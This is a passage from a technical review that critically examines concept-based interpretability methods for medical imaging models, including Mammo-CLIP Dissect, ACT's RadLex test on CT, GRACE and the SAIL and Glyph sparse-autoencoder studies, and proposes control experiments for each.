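| MIMIC-CXR, LLaVA-Med | 0.255 | 0.401 | 0.498 | 0.502 |
| MIMIC-CXR, LLaVA-Med, fine-tuned | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| MIMIC-CXR, CXR-CLIP system | 0.213 | 0.328 | 0.489 | 0.498 |
| MIMIC-CXR, CXR-CLIP system, fine-tuned | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| IU X-ray, LLaVA-Med | 0.063 | 0.122 | 0.377 | 0.387 |
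| IU X-ray, LLaVA-Med, fine-tuned | 0.326 | 0.336 | 0.468 | 0.501 |
| IU X-ray, CXR-CLIP system | 0.305 | 0.307 | 0.367 | 0.378 |
| IU X-ray, CXR-CLIP system, fine-tuned | 0.376 | 0.427 | 0.468 | 0.486 |

Keywords improved the score in every row, though often only slightly. In the system where the score rose from 0.393 to 0.486, the keywords come from the same encoder that supplies the image. They probably add little new information about the patient, but they put some of the existing information into words that the language model can use more easily.

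These scores measure the accuracy of the finished reports. The keywords look less reliable in the two cases that Salmè and colleagues show in detail. For one patient, the keywords were "pulmonary vascularity", "overt pulmonary", "right upper", "endotracheal tube" and "internal jugular". Three of the five fit the radiologist's report, which described a breathing tube, a catheter in the jugular vein and an opacity in the right upper lung. But with these keywords in the prompt, LLaVA-Med also reported "overt pulmonary edema", which the radiologist had not mentioned. The phrase "overt pulmonary" could just as well come from "no overt pulmonary edema", and the vocabulary does not record whether a phrase was negated.

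For the other patient, the keywords included "lateral view" and "appropriate clinical". The radiologist had both a frontal and a lateral view, but the researchers used only frontal images. "Lateral view" may reflect a patient subgroup, since patients who can stand are more likely to have a lateral view than those X-rayed in bed. "Appropriate clinical" comes from "in the appropriate clinical setting", a stock qualification in this patient's report. Both keywords correctly predict what the report contains, but neither names anything visible in the image.

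Such terms are likely because the vocabulary contains only two-word phrases. It can include fragments such as "right upper" but not single words such as "pneumothorax" and "atelectasis". A list drawn from RadLex would not contain "appropriate clinical", but most of its terms would be for anatomy.

Salmè and colleagues also made heat maps for two keywords in each of two cases. The map for "endotracheal tube" highlighted the area along the tube, and the map for "median sternotomy" highlighted the wires that close the breastbone after surgery. This is some evidence that those terms correspond to something in the image. But the keywords came from CXR-CLIP, while the maps show what influences the match between image and term in LLaVA-Med's encoder. The researchers also chose terms that appeared in the generated reports, so the maps do not show how often a keyword has no visible basis.

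A useful control, as for MEDCONCEPT, would be to give the language model another patient's keywords, first from a random patient and then from a similar one.

### CLEAR and the use of every score

SpLiCE selects a few terms from the list, but other methods can keep an image's similarity to every term. CLEAR, a chest X-ray method published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, scores an image against concepts drawn from radiology reports and maps the scores through a language model's embeddings. AUROC comparisons with models such as CheXzero and BiomedCLIP can show how well such a method predicts findings, but not whether its individual concept scores are correct.

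The difference follows from linear algebra. If $v$ is the image embedding and the columns of $C$ are the term embeddings, the scores are $s = C^\top v$. If the embedding has 512 numbers, the scores for any 512 terms with linearly independent embeddings determine $v$ exactly. A linear classifier trained on the scores can then do everything that one trained on the embedding can, even if none of the terms are medical.

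Mapping the scores through a language model is a stricter test, because the result depends on what the terms mean. If researchers shuffled the terms among the scores, accuracy should fall towards chance. But the overall prediction can be correct even when it is based on the wrong concepts. In the earlier hypothetical hospital, a perfect score for "tubes and lines" would have an AUROC of 0.69 for effusion over all films, even if tubes and lines were equally common with and without effusions within each group. A prediction of effusion based on that score would often be right, and an explanation listing "tubes and lines" would accurately describe the image, but neither would show that the model had detected the fluid.

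### Mammo-CLIP Dissect: naming the units of a network

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) applied a fixed list of terms to the individual units of image networks. It studied the image encoder of Mammo-CLIP, a vision-language model trained on mammograms and reports. Of the list's 763 terms, 369 concern mammography and come from radiologists, reports and BI-RADS, the standard system for reporting breast images. The other 394 are everyday words for objects, materials, colours and things in nature.

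The method needs a set of probe images and a naming model, which has both an image and a text encoder. The naming model computes the similarity between every probe image and every term. The researchers record how strongly each unit of the target network activates on the same images, and give the unit the term whose similarities across the images best match its activations. Unlike nearest-term naming, this method compares responses across images, so the target network does not need a text encoder.

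The fit between term $t$ and unit $k$ is

$$\mathrm{sim}(t,k) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[p(t \mid D_k)\big] - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where $D_k$ is the set of images that most activate the unit, usually 100 of them. The first part is high if the naming model finds that the term suits those images. The second part, with $\lambda = 1$, penalises terms that suit images in general, which reduces the problem of names such as "liver" that fit every patient.

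By this method, the mammography-trained encoder had learned 298 of the 763 terms. It missed 129 mammography terms, so the 298 must include 240 of the 369 mammography terms (65%) and 58 of the 394 everyday ones (15%). Most of the everyday terms presumably don't describe anything on a mammogram, so they serve as a rough control. If mammography terms passed by accident at the same rate, that would account for about 54 of the 240.

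The criterion for calling a term learned is also lenient, because the term's similarity to a unit only has to reach the average over all units and terms in that layer. The best of 763 terms for a unit always matches it at least as well as the average term does, so even a unit with no clear meaning could often pass.

After Salahuddin and colleagues removed missing terms that closely resembled learned ones, 54 distinct mammography terms remained that the encoder had not learned. Of these, 24 belong to ultrasound or MRI, so their absence is reassuring. Six concern architectural distortion, in which breast tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern. This distortion is clinically important, and the researchers suggest that the encoder may have missed it because it is subtle and perhaps rare in the training data.

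Another possibility is that the naming model could not recognise architectural distortion. Mammo-CLIP supplied both the target encoder and the naming model in this experiment. If its text and image embeddings do not match for this finding, the method cannot give that name to any unit, even one that responds to the finding. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations without the naming model by calculating each unit's AUROC for the finding on mammograms where radiologists have marked it.

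### Errors passed on by the naming model

The naming model can also give units names that are too specific. All five of the best terms for one unit contained the word "calcification", and its five most activating images all showed calcifications. A radiologist confirmed three of the terms on the images. A fourth, "secretory calcification", was not visible, and the fifth, "stable calcification", can't be confirmed without an earlier examination. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the method sometimes responds to the keyword and ignores the rest of the phrase. The evidence supports naming this unit "calcification", but not any of the longer terms.

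The evidence for another unit is weaker. Four of its five best terms mentioned implants, including "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms cannot show. Four of its five most activating images had implants. But half of the 84 probe images had implants, so a unit unrelated to implants would have at least four implant images in its top five about 18% of the time. With many units to choose from, some would look like implant detectors by luck. The researchers also set the size of $D_k$ to 84 here, so it contained every probe image, and the unit could affect its name only through the weight each image received.

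Changing the naming model can reverse a comparison between networks. In the main experiment, the mammography-trained encoder learned many more terms than one trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The naming model for the ImageNet encoder combined that encoder with a text encoder trained separately on biomedical text, so it may have matched images to terms poorly. When the researchers used CLIP to name the units of both encoders and probed them with everyday photographs, the ImageNet encoder learned more terms, including more mammography terms. Those photographs do not show mammographic findings, so a mammography term counted as learned in that test is not evidence that the encoder recognises the finding.

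A fairer comparison would use Mammo-CLIP to name the units of both encoders on the same mammograms. The researchers did keep the naming model fixed when they studied fine-tuning. An encoder fine-tuned to detect suspicious calcifications reached an AUROC of 0.975. Its last layer gained seven terms for the form of calcifications, such as "eggshell calcification" and "skin calcification", and lost three, including "amorphous calcification". The gained terms are mostly for benign types, while the researchers associate the amorphous type with malignancy. The classifier may need to recognise benign calcifications to rule them out, or the names may again reflect only the keyword, and the high AUROC is compatible with both explanations.

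### GRACE: when different vocabularies work equally well

In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) report that their method, GRACE, is robust to the choice of vocabulary. They tested it on everyday images and videos, not medical ones.

GRACE learns one procedure for all images, whereas SpLiCE solves a new optimization problem for each. GRACE computes the cosine similarity between the image and every term, uses a small network to scale down the less relevant terms, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then applies a learned rotation to the term embeddings, which preserves the angles between them, and takes their weighted sum as the reconstruction. Peirone and colleagues argue that an exact reconstruction from terms is impossible because images and text have different geometries. They instead train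 GRACE to keep each reconstruction closer to its own image than to any other and to preserve the similarities between images.

The table compares GRACE's zero-shot accuracy when using two vocabularies, one taken from captions generated for ImageNet and the other from the web captions used to build SpLiCE's vocabulary.

| Vocabulary | Terms | ImageNet | Food photographs | Flower photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
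| ImageNet captions | 18,490 | 48.0% | 62.7% | 32.1% |
| Web captions | 15,000 | 47.4% | 61.6% | 25.1% |
| Original CLIP embedding | n/a | 61.9% | 80.9% | 63.4% |

On ImageNet and food, the two vocabularies perform almost equally. On flowers, they differ by seven percentage points and both score far below CLIP, so the robustness has limits. For videos, the researchers compared the weights with human judgements of video similarity. The rank correlation was 0.56 with 2,139 terms from captions, 0.52 with 414 terms written by GPT-5.4 and 0.42 with a reduced list of 79 terms.

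This robustness is useful in practice, but it weakens the argument that good performance shows the terms are correct. If two lists work equally well, their performance gives no reason to prefer one list's terms over the other's. Both could still be right if they described each image in equivalent words, such as "mop" in one and "clean" in the other. The vocabulary comparisons measure task performance and agreement with human similarity judgements, but not whether different lists give equivalent descriptions of the same image.

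Some of the descriptions are not literal. The strongest term for rickshaws was "tokyo", and "casio g", apparently from a watch brand, was among the top terms for oscilloscopes. Peirone and colleagues present these as biases their method helps reveal. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a term for a ward or a device that accompanies the finding.

GRACE's training could even encourage this, because one loss term pushes images from the same category towards the same weights and images from different categories towards different ones. The categories were ImageNet classes or types of activity such as cooking. If researchers used wards or hospitals as categories for radiographs, the loss would directly reward terms that mark population modes. If they used diagnoses, it would encourage the same description for every patient with an effusion, regardless of other findings.

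Another experiment by Peirone and colleagues shows that accurate predictions and good explanations don't always go together. They varied how freely GRACE could move the term embeddings before reconstruction, and measured how often it matched a sentence to the right video out of five.

| Treatment of the term embeddings | Correct matches | Correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 75.9% | 0.54 |
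| Rotation only | 81.4% | 0.51 |
| Any linear map | 81.3% | 0.48 |

The version that left the terms unchanged made the most mistakes, but its weights agreed best with human judgements. Allowing any linear map improved the matching but made the weights less like those judgements.

Peirone and colleagues also removed the highest-weighted term from some descriptions. The estimated similarity of two videos then fell considerably with SpLiCE but barely changed with GRACE. They interpret GRACE's small change as robustness, since the videos remained similar in other respects. It also means that the removed term had little influence on GRACE's result, so a user should not take that term as the reason for the result. They do not claim a causal link between the terms and the model's behaviour.

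For radiology, a more informative test of robustness would examine one term at a time. Researchers could keep "pleural effusion" on the list, vary the other terms, and measure each time how well the weight on "pleural effusion" separates patients with effusions from otherwise similar patients without them. In the two-dimensional example, adding "heart failure" reduced that weight from 0.6 to zero, although the image had not changed and the overall fit was slightly better.

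## Testing embeddings of CT findings against RadLex

None of the methods described so far tests whether embeddings reflect how a clinical vocabulary arranges its terms. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) tested this with RadLex in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, as part of their work on ACT, a system for CT scans. The more steps separated two findings in RadLex, the further apart phrases about them tended to lie in embedding space. But these embeddings came from a text-only language model, so the result doesn't depend on the CT scans. In separate tests that did use the images, ACT did better than other models on average but scored below chance on fatty liver.

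### How ACT links phrases to scans

Wu and colleagues first trained a contrastive model on CT scans and reports from 38,317 patients. Of these, 20,000 came from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest scans, and the rest from Merlin's collection of abdominal scans. The image encoder turns each slice of a scan into a vector, and a small network combines the slices into a single embedding of 768 numbers. Training matched this embedding with the "impression" section of the report.

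The phrases come from the "findings" section instead. The researchers gave about 48,000 findings sections to a language model, Qwen3.5, and asked it to list the descriptive observations in each. Removing exact duplicates left 376,194 observations. The researchers kept negated phrases and near-duplicates, so "left pleural effusion", "pleural effusions" and "no pleural effusion detected" are separate entries.

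Each observation $j$ has two embeddings. ACT's own text encoder produces $c_j$, which has 768 numbers and can be compared with images. F2LLM, a language model for embedding text, produces $e_j$, which has 5,120 numbers. For a scan with image embedding $z$, where all these vectors have length 1, ACT computes

$$s_j = z \cdot c_j, \qquad h = \frac{\sum_j s_j e_j}{\lVert \sum_j s_j e_j \rVert}$$

ACT measures how similar the scan is to each observation, then sums the observations' F2LLM embeddings, weighted by those similarities. Wu and colleagues adapted this step from CLEAR, the chest X-ray method discussed above. All 376,194 observations contribute to the sum, including pairs that contradict each other, whereas SpLiCE would select a few terms.

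The sum is a fixed matrix multiplied by $z$, so $h$ contains no information about the scan that $z$ lacks. The advantage of $h$ is that researchers can compare it directly with F2LLM's embedding of any phrase.

### Distance in RadLex and distance between embeddings

The researchers used the "clinical finding" branch of RadLex release 4.3. They assigned an observation to a RadLex identifier if it contained, word for word, one of that identifier's active English names, synonyms or acronyms. They excluded obsolete and ambiguous terms. This mapped 20,307 observations (5.4%) to 361 identifiers.

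The researchers measured the separation between two identifiers by the number of "is a" links on the shortest path between them, so a term is one step from its parent and two steps from its parent's other children. For each separation from one to five steps, they sampled up to 200 pairs of identifiers, and up to 100 pairs of observations for each pair of identifiers. This gave 48,281 pairs of observations from 883 pairs of identifiers. For each pair of observations, they calculated the Euclidean distance between the two F2LLM embeddings in all 5,120 dimensions.

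The average distance rose from 1.061 at one step to 1.285 at five, and the rank correlation between steps and distance was 0.565. For vectors of length 1, those averages correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.44 and 0.17. Each increase up to four steps was statistically significant, but the increase from four to five was not ($p = 0.059$).

The trend is clear, but individual pairs vary a lot around it. If the trend is linear and the five groups are similar in size, the correlation implies a standard deviation of about 0.12 within each group, roughly twice the average increase per step. A random pair at five steps would then be further apart than a random pair at one step about 91% of the time. For groups that differ by a single step, the figure would be only about 63%.

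The published p-values are probably too small because the pairs of identifiers are not independent. The 883 pairs are drawn from 361 identifiers, so each identifier appears about five times on average. Wu and colleagues sensibly averaged the observations for each pair before testing, but this does not remove the dependence between pairs.

Shared wording could also explain part of the trend. Every mapped observation contains a RadLex name, and neighbouring terms are likely to share words. Almost any text embedding, even one not trained on medical text, would place "rib fracture" near "fracture". Researchers could control for this by repeating the analysis on pairs that share no words, or by comparing F2LLM with a method that only counts words.

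### Agreement with RadLex is a property of the text

The distances in this test depend only on F2LLM. If ACT's image encoder returned random numbers for every scan, the correlation with RadLex would still be 0.565. The test therefore shows that phrases with related meanings lie close together, but not that the image encoder detects the findings they describe. The same limit applies to a second check, in which observations from another hospital's reports fell among similar observations from the original reports.

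Wu and colleagues use the RadLex result more narrowly, to support an assumption behind their later interpretation of classifiers. They interpret a classifier by finding the observations that lie in the direction of its weights. This works only if the observations near that direction have related meanings.

However, one phrase can affirm a finding that a related phrase negates. The paper gives eight example phrases from the second hospital, with the closest affirmative and negated observations from the original reports. The table shows the shortest distances for five of these phrases.

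| Example phrase | Nearest affirmative observation | Nearest negated observation |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary nodules present | 0.539 | 0.700 |
| Coronary calcification is seen | 0.527 | 0.762 |
| Adrenal nodules unchanged | 0.481 | 0.608 |
| Renal calculi | 0.689 | 0.718 |
| Hepatic mass | 0.737 | 0.684 |

The observation "no hepatic mass" is closer to "hepatic mass" than any of the affirmative observations listed. All five negated observations are also much closer than 1.061, the average distance between two findings one step apart in RadLex. A short distance can therefore mean "same topic" rather than "same finding in the patient". These examples do not show how often this happens, because they were selected and exclude exact matches.

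An image version of the test would group scans by finding, average the image embeddings in each group and compare the distances between averages with RadLex. The result would be hard to interpret whether or not the distances matched RadLex. Findings that often occur in the same patients would have similar averages, whatever their positions in RadLex. An encoder could also detect every finding without its distances matching RadLex, because unrelated disorders can look alike on CT. Schrodi and colleagues found a similar mismatch between text and images in everyday photographs.

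### Why so few observations map to RadLex

The figure of 5.4% reflects the matching procedure more than RadLex itself. The researchers searched only the "clinical finding" branch, which holds about 5% of RadLex's concepts. Observations about normal anatomy could match only if they also named a finding from that branch. Observations whose only RadLex term, such as "infiltrate", is in the separate branch for imaging observations could not match.

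An observation can match a RadLex term even if it includes a modifier, so "left pleural effusion" can match "pleural effusion". The researchers had removed duplicates, and an average of 56 different observations still map to each identifier, which would be impossible if the whole observation had to equal a RadLex name. A modifier prevents a match if it falls between the words of the term. A change in word form can also prevent one. For example, "atherosclerotic changes" does not contain "atherosclerosis".

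Negated observations can probably match too, since the paper's matching rules do not mention excluding them. If so, "no pleural effusion detected" would get the same identifier as "left pleural effusion". Many reports also express the absence of disease without naming a finding, as in "the liver is normal in size", and such statements match nothing in this branch.

People can map much more of a report to RadLex when they are allowed to split its phrases and use the whole vocabulary. Datta and colleagues (2020) annotated 50 reports on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and X-rays of infants. They marked 1,706 mentions of findings, body parts, devices, modifiers and other entities, and linked all but 151 of them (about 9%) to a total of 449 RadLex concepts. But only 282 of the mentions were clinical findings, while 651 were modifiers and 384 were anatomical, so the coverage of findings alone could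 differ.

The annotators first looked for the exact wording, then for a different word order, then for synonyms, and finally searched the web for the closest meaning. They split compound phrases into parts. For example, they split "right middle lobe" into "middle lobe of lung" and "right", because RadLex had no term for the middle lobe of the right lung, although it had one for the upper lobe. One of ACT's observations, "calcific atherosclerotic changes in the thoracoabdominal aorta and coronary artery walls", would also need several identifiers.

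Some common findings, including "cardiomegaly", "hydropneumothorax" and "portal venous gas", had no RadLex term. Cardiomegaly appears in several of MedSAE's feature names, so even a feature that detected an enlarged heart perfectly might have had no exact RadLex name when Datta and colleagues wrote.

The correct mapping also depends on context. In reports about the heart, the annotators mapped "microangiopathic changes" to "microvascular ischemia", which RadLex lists under cardiovascular disorders, but in reports about the brain they gave the same phrase no identifier. Matching by wording alone cannot make this distinction. Even with instructions and context, the two annotators chose the same concept for only 76.7% of mentions.

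Datta and colleagues then automated the mapping in two stages. After expanding abbreviations and synonyms, they used a keyword search, BM25, to retrieve ten candidate concepts for each mention. BERT, a language model further trained on clinical notes, then chose among them. The correct concept was among the ten candidates for 88.4% of mentions. The top search result was correct for 76.1% of mentions, and the best version of BERT raised this only to 78.4%. These figures apply to mentions that people had already marked. A separate model that located mentions in the text had an F1 score of 75.9%, so the accuracy of the whole process would be lower.

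Newer systems can give a general language model detailed instructions for this work. The prompt in *Uncovering Knowledge Gaps in Radiology Report Generation Models through Knowledge Graphs* (2024) asks for single words where possible and has separate categories for disorders that are present and those that are absent. This would deal with some of the compound and negated phrases that ACT keeps whole. *ReportQA* (2026) maps findings to fixed trees of terms. Its prompt requires the answer "Other" when nothing fits and forbids choosing a merely plausible term from another tree, so a finding can remain unnamed, which nearest-term naming does not allow. Instructions alone don't show that the mappings are accurate, so researchers who applied them to ACT's observations would need to check a sample by hand.

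### Tests of findings on CT scans

Wu and colleagues tested the image encoder on scans from 25,183 patients who were not in the training data. For 22,960 of these patients, they used paired prompts to measure zero-shot classification of findings. These tests used ACT's own image and text encoders, not F2LLM or RadLex. The table compares ACT's average AUROC on each set of scans with that of the best of five other models.

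| Test scans | Findings | ACT | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-RATE, chest | 18 | 0.749 | 0.727 (CT-CLIP) |
| Penn Medicine BioBank, chest | 18 | 0.689 | 0.620 (MedSigLIP) |
| Penn Medicine BioBank, abdomen | 30 | 0.683 | 0.656 (Merlin) |
| RSNA 2023, abdominal injuries | 9 | 0.675 | 0.628 (MedSigLIP) |

The averages hide large differences between findings. For pleural effusion, ACT's AUROC was 0.954 on CT-RATE and 0.890 on the biobank's chest scans. For bowel obstruction it was 0.849, compared with 0.584 for the next-best model. But for lung nodules on the biobank's scans it was 0.493, no better than chance.

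ACT's AUROC for hepatic steatosis (fatty liver) was only 0.355, compared with 0.629 for Merlin. ACT therefore ranked a patient without the condition above a patient with it in nearly two-thirds of comparisons. The image embedding may contain relevant information that the prompts connect to the wrong answer, and a linear probe could reveal that information. The RadLex test would miss this kind of problem because F2LLM can place "hepatic steatosis" near related liver disorders whether or not ACT recognises it on a scan.

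The high scores for effusion are hard to explain by a simple population mode, a feature that only separates two groups of patients. By the limit derived earlier, such a feature would need an odds ratio of about 430 between group and effusion to reach an AUROC of 0.954. However, a score that tracks severity of illness more finely could exceed that limit, and the researchers did not rule this out by comparing otherwise similar patients.

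On 313 scans where annotators had outlined the abnormality, the correlation between its size and ACT's score was 0.58 for consolidation and 0.52 for thickened septa in the lungs, but only 0.17 for nodules. For the first two, the score seems to reflect how much disease is visible. But patients with more consolidation are also likely to be sicker in other ways, so the score could still partly reflect the type of patient.

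The reference labels add some uncertainty. For the biobank, the researchers derived labels from reports, using rules they had calibrated on the labels of the CT-RATE test scans. Radiologists did not reread the images to produce either set of labels.

### Predicting 221 diagnoses

The remaining 2,223 patients had CT pulmonary angiography, a contrast scan for finding clots in the arteries of the lungs. ACT had not been trained on this type of scan. Wu and colleagues tested whether ACT's representation $h$ could predict 221 diagnoses, or "phenotypes", defined by codes from the same hospital visit.

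Without training on diagnosis labels, ACT reached an average AUROC of 0.651 and CT-CLIP reached 0.572. With linear probes, they reached 0.709 and 0.662. The two models differ in training data and embedding length, so the researchers do not claim that the observations caused the improvement. Comparing a probe on $h$ with a probe on ACT's original embedding $z$ would isolate the effect of the observations.

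The probes performed well on average, but not on acute pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung arteries and the diagnosis for which doctors order these scans. The probe for embolism had an AUROC of 0.563, compared with 0.732 for hypertension and 0.820 for dependence on a ventilator or supplemental oxygen.

The researchers then looked for the observations that aligned most closely with each probe's weights. Only 97 different observations filled the 221 top positions. The phrase about calcified plaque in the aorta and coronary arteries came first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Another phrase, about widened bile ducts, came first for 15, including dependence on a ventilator or oxygen.

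We would expect these results if many probes respond to broad types of patient. Wu and colleagues suggest age-related vascular disease, acute lung disease and previous medical care as possible explanations. For other diagnoses, such as bronchiectasis and pneumonia, the leading observations described the disease or something closely related.

The method compares a probe with text embeddings but does not consider how similar each scan is to the observation. A phrase about calcified arteries can therefore rank first even if calcification did not influence the prediction for any particular patient. For this reason, the researchers call these directions "candidate" proxies. Calculating the osteoporosis probe's AUROC within narrow age bands would show how much of its apparent success comes from age.

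### Restricting the predictor to named observations

Wu and colleagues also tried to remove the unrelated observations. For each diagnosis, clinicians defined keyword rules that kept observations directly or indirectly related to it and excluded others, such as mentions of tubes, drains and stents. No observation qualified for 135 diagnoses. For the other 86, the researchers recalculated $h$ from only the permitted observations and trained a new probe.

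The average AUROC rose from 0.741 to 0.751, although half of the restricted sets contained at most 1,744 observations. AUROC was higher for 55 diagnoses and lower for 31.

| Diagnosis | Observations kept | AUROC, all observations | AUROC, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal pneumonia | 16,325 | 0.744 | 0.794 |
| Congestive heart failure | 3,466 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| Osteoporosis | 477 | 0.758 | 0.809 |
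| Acute pulmonary embolism | 56 | 0.564 | 0.571 |
| Urinary tract infection | 26 | 0.695 | 0.718 |

The researchers conclude that a predictor can use more appropriate observations without losing accuracy. Restricting the observations changes their names, but it may not limit the information available to the probe as much as it seems to. As with CLEAR, enough similarity scores can reproduce the whole image embedding. For ACT, 768 observations could be enough, and more than half of the restricted sets are larger than that. A probe limited to phrases about heart failure could still recover a patient's age from small differences between the scores.

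Smaller sets make this less likely but do not rule it out. CT pulmonary angiography shows the chest, not the bladder, yet 26 observations chosen for urinary tract infection predicted that diagnosis slightly better than the full set did. The probe may be using some general sign of age or illness that affects the image's similarity to those phrases.

Researchers could test this by giving each probe the same number of observations chosen for an unrelated diagnosis. If 26 phrases about gallstones predicted urinary tract infection as well as the original 26 did, the meaning of the original phrases would not explain the prediction.

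## Comparisons with untrained encoders, encoders trained without reports, and repeated runs

Most of the encoders discussed so far learned from reports or from labels taken from reports. A feature with a clinical name might depend on this training, or it might reflect shapes and brightness that almost any network would pick up. Researchers can test this by repeating the analysis on encoders trained without reports and on an untrained network with random weights. They can also retrain the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to see whether the same feature appears again.

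### SAIL: two trained encoders and an untrained one

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) compared three encoders in a project called SAIL. BiomedParse is a biomedical model trained to outline structures named in a text prompt. DINOv3 is a general-purpose model trained on images alone. The third has BiomedParse's architecture but random weights. The researchers used 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans in the public TotalSegmentator dataset, and held out the scans from three of the ten institutions for testing.

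They trained Matryoshka SAEs, which are named after Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary SAE only has to reconstruct an embedding from its full set of features. In SAIL's largest version, the first 128 features also had to reconstruct it on their own, as did the first 512 and the first 2,048 of the 8,192 features. Training minimises the average error over these four nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\ell=1}^{4} \lVert x - \hat{x}_\ell\rVert_2^2$$

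where $\hat{x}_\ell$ is the reconstruction from the $\ell$-th dictionary. The first 128 features contribute to all four terms, so training favours using them for broad, common properties and leaving details to later features. In the SAEs chosen for closer study, the median feature in the first level activated on about 40,000 slices for BiomedParse and 17,000 for DINOv3. In the last level, the figures were 1,200 and 152.

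### What the untrained encoder scored

Wesp and colleagues trained 32 SAE configurations for each encoder. The table shows the ranges they report, with AUROC averaged over anatomy recognition tasks.

| Measure | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Untrained BiomedParse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained ($R^2$) | 0.890 to 0.941 | 0.649 to 0.841 | 0.587 to 0.915 |
| AUROC from sparse features | up to 0.82 | up to 0.85 | 0.606 to 0.651 |
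| Monosemanticity | 0.036 to 0.394 | 0.356 to 0.714 | 0.038 to 0.202 |
| Retrieval quality kept with five features | 97.7% | 92.8% | not tested |
| Names the judge ranked first | 70 of 100 | 83 of 100 | not tested |

The untrained encoder's best $R^2$, 0.915, is higher than any of DINOv3's. An SAE can therefore reconstruct embeddings well even if the encoder has learned nothing, so the fact that MedSAE explains 98% of variance is not evidence that its features have clinical meaning.

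The AUROC separates trained from untrained encoders much better, although the untrained encoder still scores above chance. Its random filters preserve some information about the brightness and shape of an image, which presumably helps distinguish a head from a pelvis.

With ten features, BiomedParse kept 87.8% of its original embedding's AUROC, and DINOv3 kept 82.4%. These percentages are high partly because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is 55% of the 0.907 that BiomedParse's original embedding scored. The untrained encoder's sparse features kept 67% to 72%. Ten features kept about 73% of the original embedding's advantage over chance for BiomedParse and about 61% for DINOv3.

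SAIL's monosemanticity score differs from the one described earlier. It takes the ten slices that most activate a feature and computes

$$M = C \cdot \left(1 - \frac{H}{\log 121}\right)$$

where $C$ is the average overlap between the slices' sets of visible organs, and $H$ is the entropy of the organ counts over 121 organ labels. A feature scores highly if its top slices all show the same few organs. Each configuration's score is the average over its ten best features.

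The untrained encoder scores well below DINOv3. Wesp and colleagues write that it also falls well below BiomedParse, but BiomedParse's weakest configurations score no higher than the untrained encoder's. The choice of SAE can therefore matter as much as whether the encoder was trained.

The score also favours body regions with few labelled organs. A feature can reach 0.714, DINOv3's best average, only if its top slices show no more than the equivalent of four equally common organs. The dataset has nearly 500 slices per scan, so neighbouring slices from one scan could make a feature look more consistent than it is. Taking at most one slice from each patient would prevent this.

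### Names for anatomy and acquisition

For image retrieval, Wesp and colleagues represented each image by its five most active features and measured how similar the retrieved images were to the query in the encoder's original embedding. For BiomedParse, the average cosine similarity was 0.954, compared with 0.976 when they searched with the full embedding. The ratio of the two is the 97.7% in the table. Using a single feature gave 0.93.

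Like other cosine similarities, these figures need a baseline from randomly chosen images. If two random slices had a similarity of 0.90, five features would have kept about 71% of the possible improvement. The untrained encoder could also score highly on this measure, because untrained networks also produce embeddings that are close together.

The researchers used MedGemma to name the 100 most monosemantic features from each trained encoder. For each feature, MedGemma received five varied images from the feature's top 20, along with metadata on scan type, orientation, anatomy and patient demographics. A separate run of MedGemma then received the same images and ranked the true description against four descriptions of other features. Guessing would rank the true description first for 20 of 100 features.

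This is an easier test than MedSAE's, because the judge sees the images the description is based on. A description such as "axial CT of the abdomen" would also be easy to tell from one of a brain MRI. Wesp and colleagues left out the untrained encoder because it lacked semantic structure. Including it would have shown how easy the test is, since a feature that responds only to the outline of the body might also have received a name the judge could recognise.

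The resulting names mostly describe anatomy, acquisition and some patient demographics, not disease. The method made this likely, because the researchers selected features by organ labels, gave MedGemma metadata on these topics, and used a dataset that they say excludes pathological cases. SAIL is therefore evidence that an encoder can have recognisable anatomical features without learning from reports, but it does not test whether the same is true of findings such as effusions.

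DINOv3 is the clearer example, because BiomedParse learned from named structures. Encoders trained on images alone also retained demographic information, as described earlier. To measure directly what reports contribute, researchers could train one architecture on the same radiographs with and without their reports, and keep a third copy untrained. They could then compare how well features from each detect a finding among otherwise similar patients.

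### Glyph: features with no counterpart in the report

A model trained on reports can also have features that the reports do not explain. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in data from 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans. They embedded the scans with Merlin, the reports with a general language model and the laboratory results with a model of their own. They trained a separate Matryoshka SAE on each kind of embedding at one hospital, then applied all three unchanged to new patients there and at other sites.

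The SAEs produced 3,315 features from reports, 627 from laboratory results and 343 from images. Holland and colleagues note that the report features were finer-grained, even though a report is a compressed description of the scan. They kept the 397 features that predicted at least one of 141 diagnoses first recorded one to four years later.

For each of these image features, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, received the reports of 20 patients with high activation and 20 with little or none, and summarised how the first group differed. It then used the summary in a detection test on 40 new reports. The researchers called a feature interpretable if at least 75% of the model's answers were correct. Random answers would reach this threshold for only about one feature in 500, so luck matters much less here than in MedSAE.

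By this standard, 52.5% of the image features were interpretable from reports, compared with 88.6% of the report features. The interpretable features include ones named "ascites", "splenomegaly" (an enlarged spleen) and "aortic calcification". The comparison patients were not matched, so these names don't prove that the features detect those findings. Holland and colleagues suggest that future work compare clinically similar patients.

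Two of the features without a clear counterpart in the reports received closer study. Radiologists looked at scans retrieved by one of them, I76, and found severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. The feature also predicted later pneumonia and sepsis.

The other feature, I87, remains unexplained. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, from every disease group, and most of these associations recurred at the other sites. The researchers traced its activation to the liver, spleen, duodenum and nearby veins by covering parts of 15 scans. I87 correlated with previous gallbladder removal and, more weakly, with cirrhosis and liver transplants, but these did not fully account for its predictions. Holland and colleagues say Merlin may have learned a previously unrecognised sign of disease.

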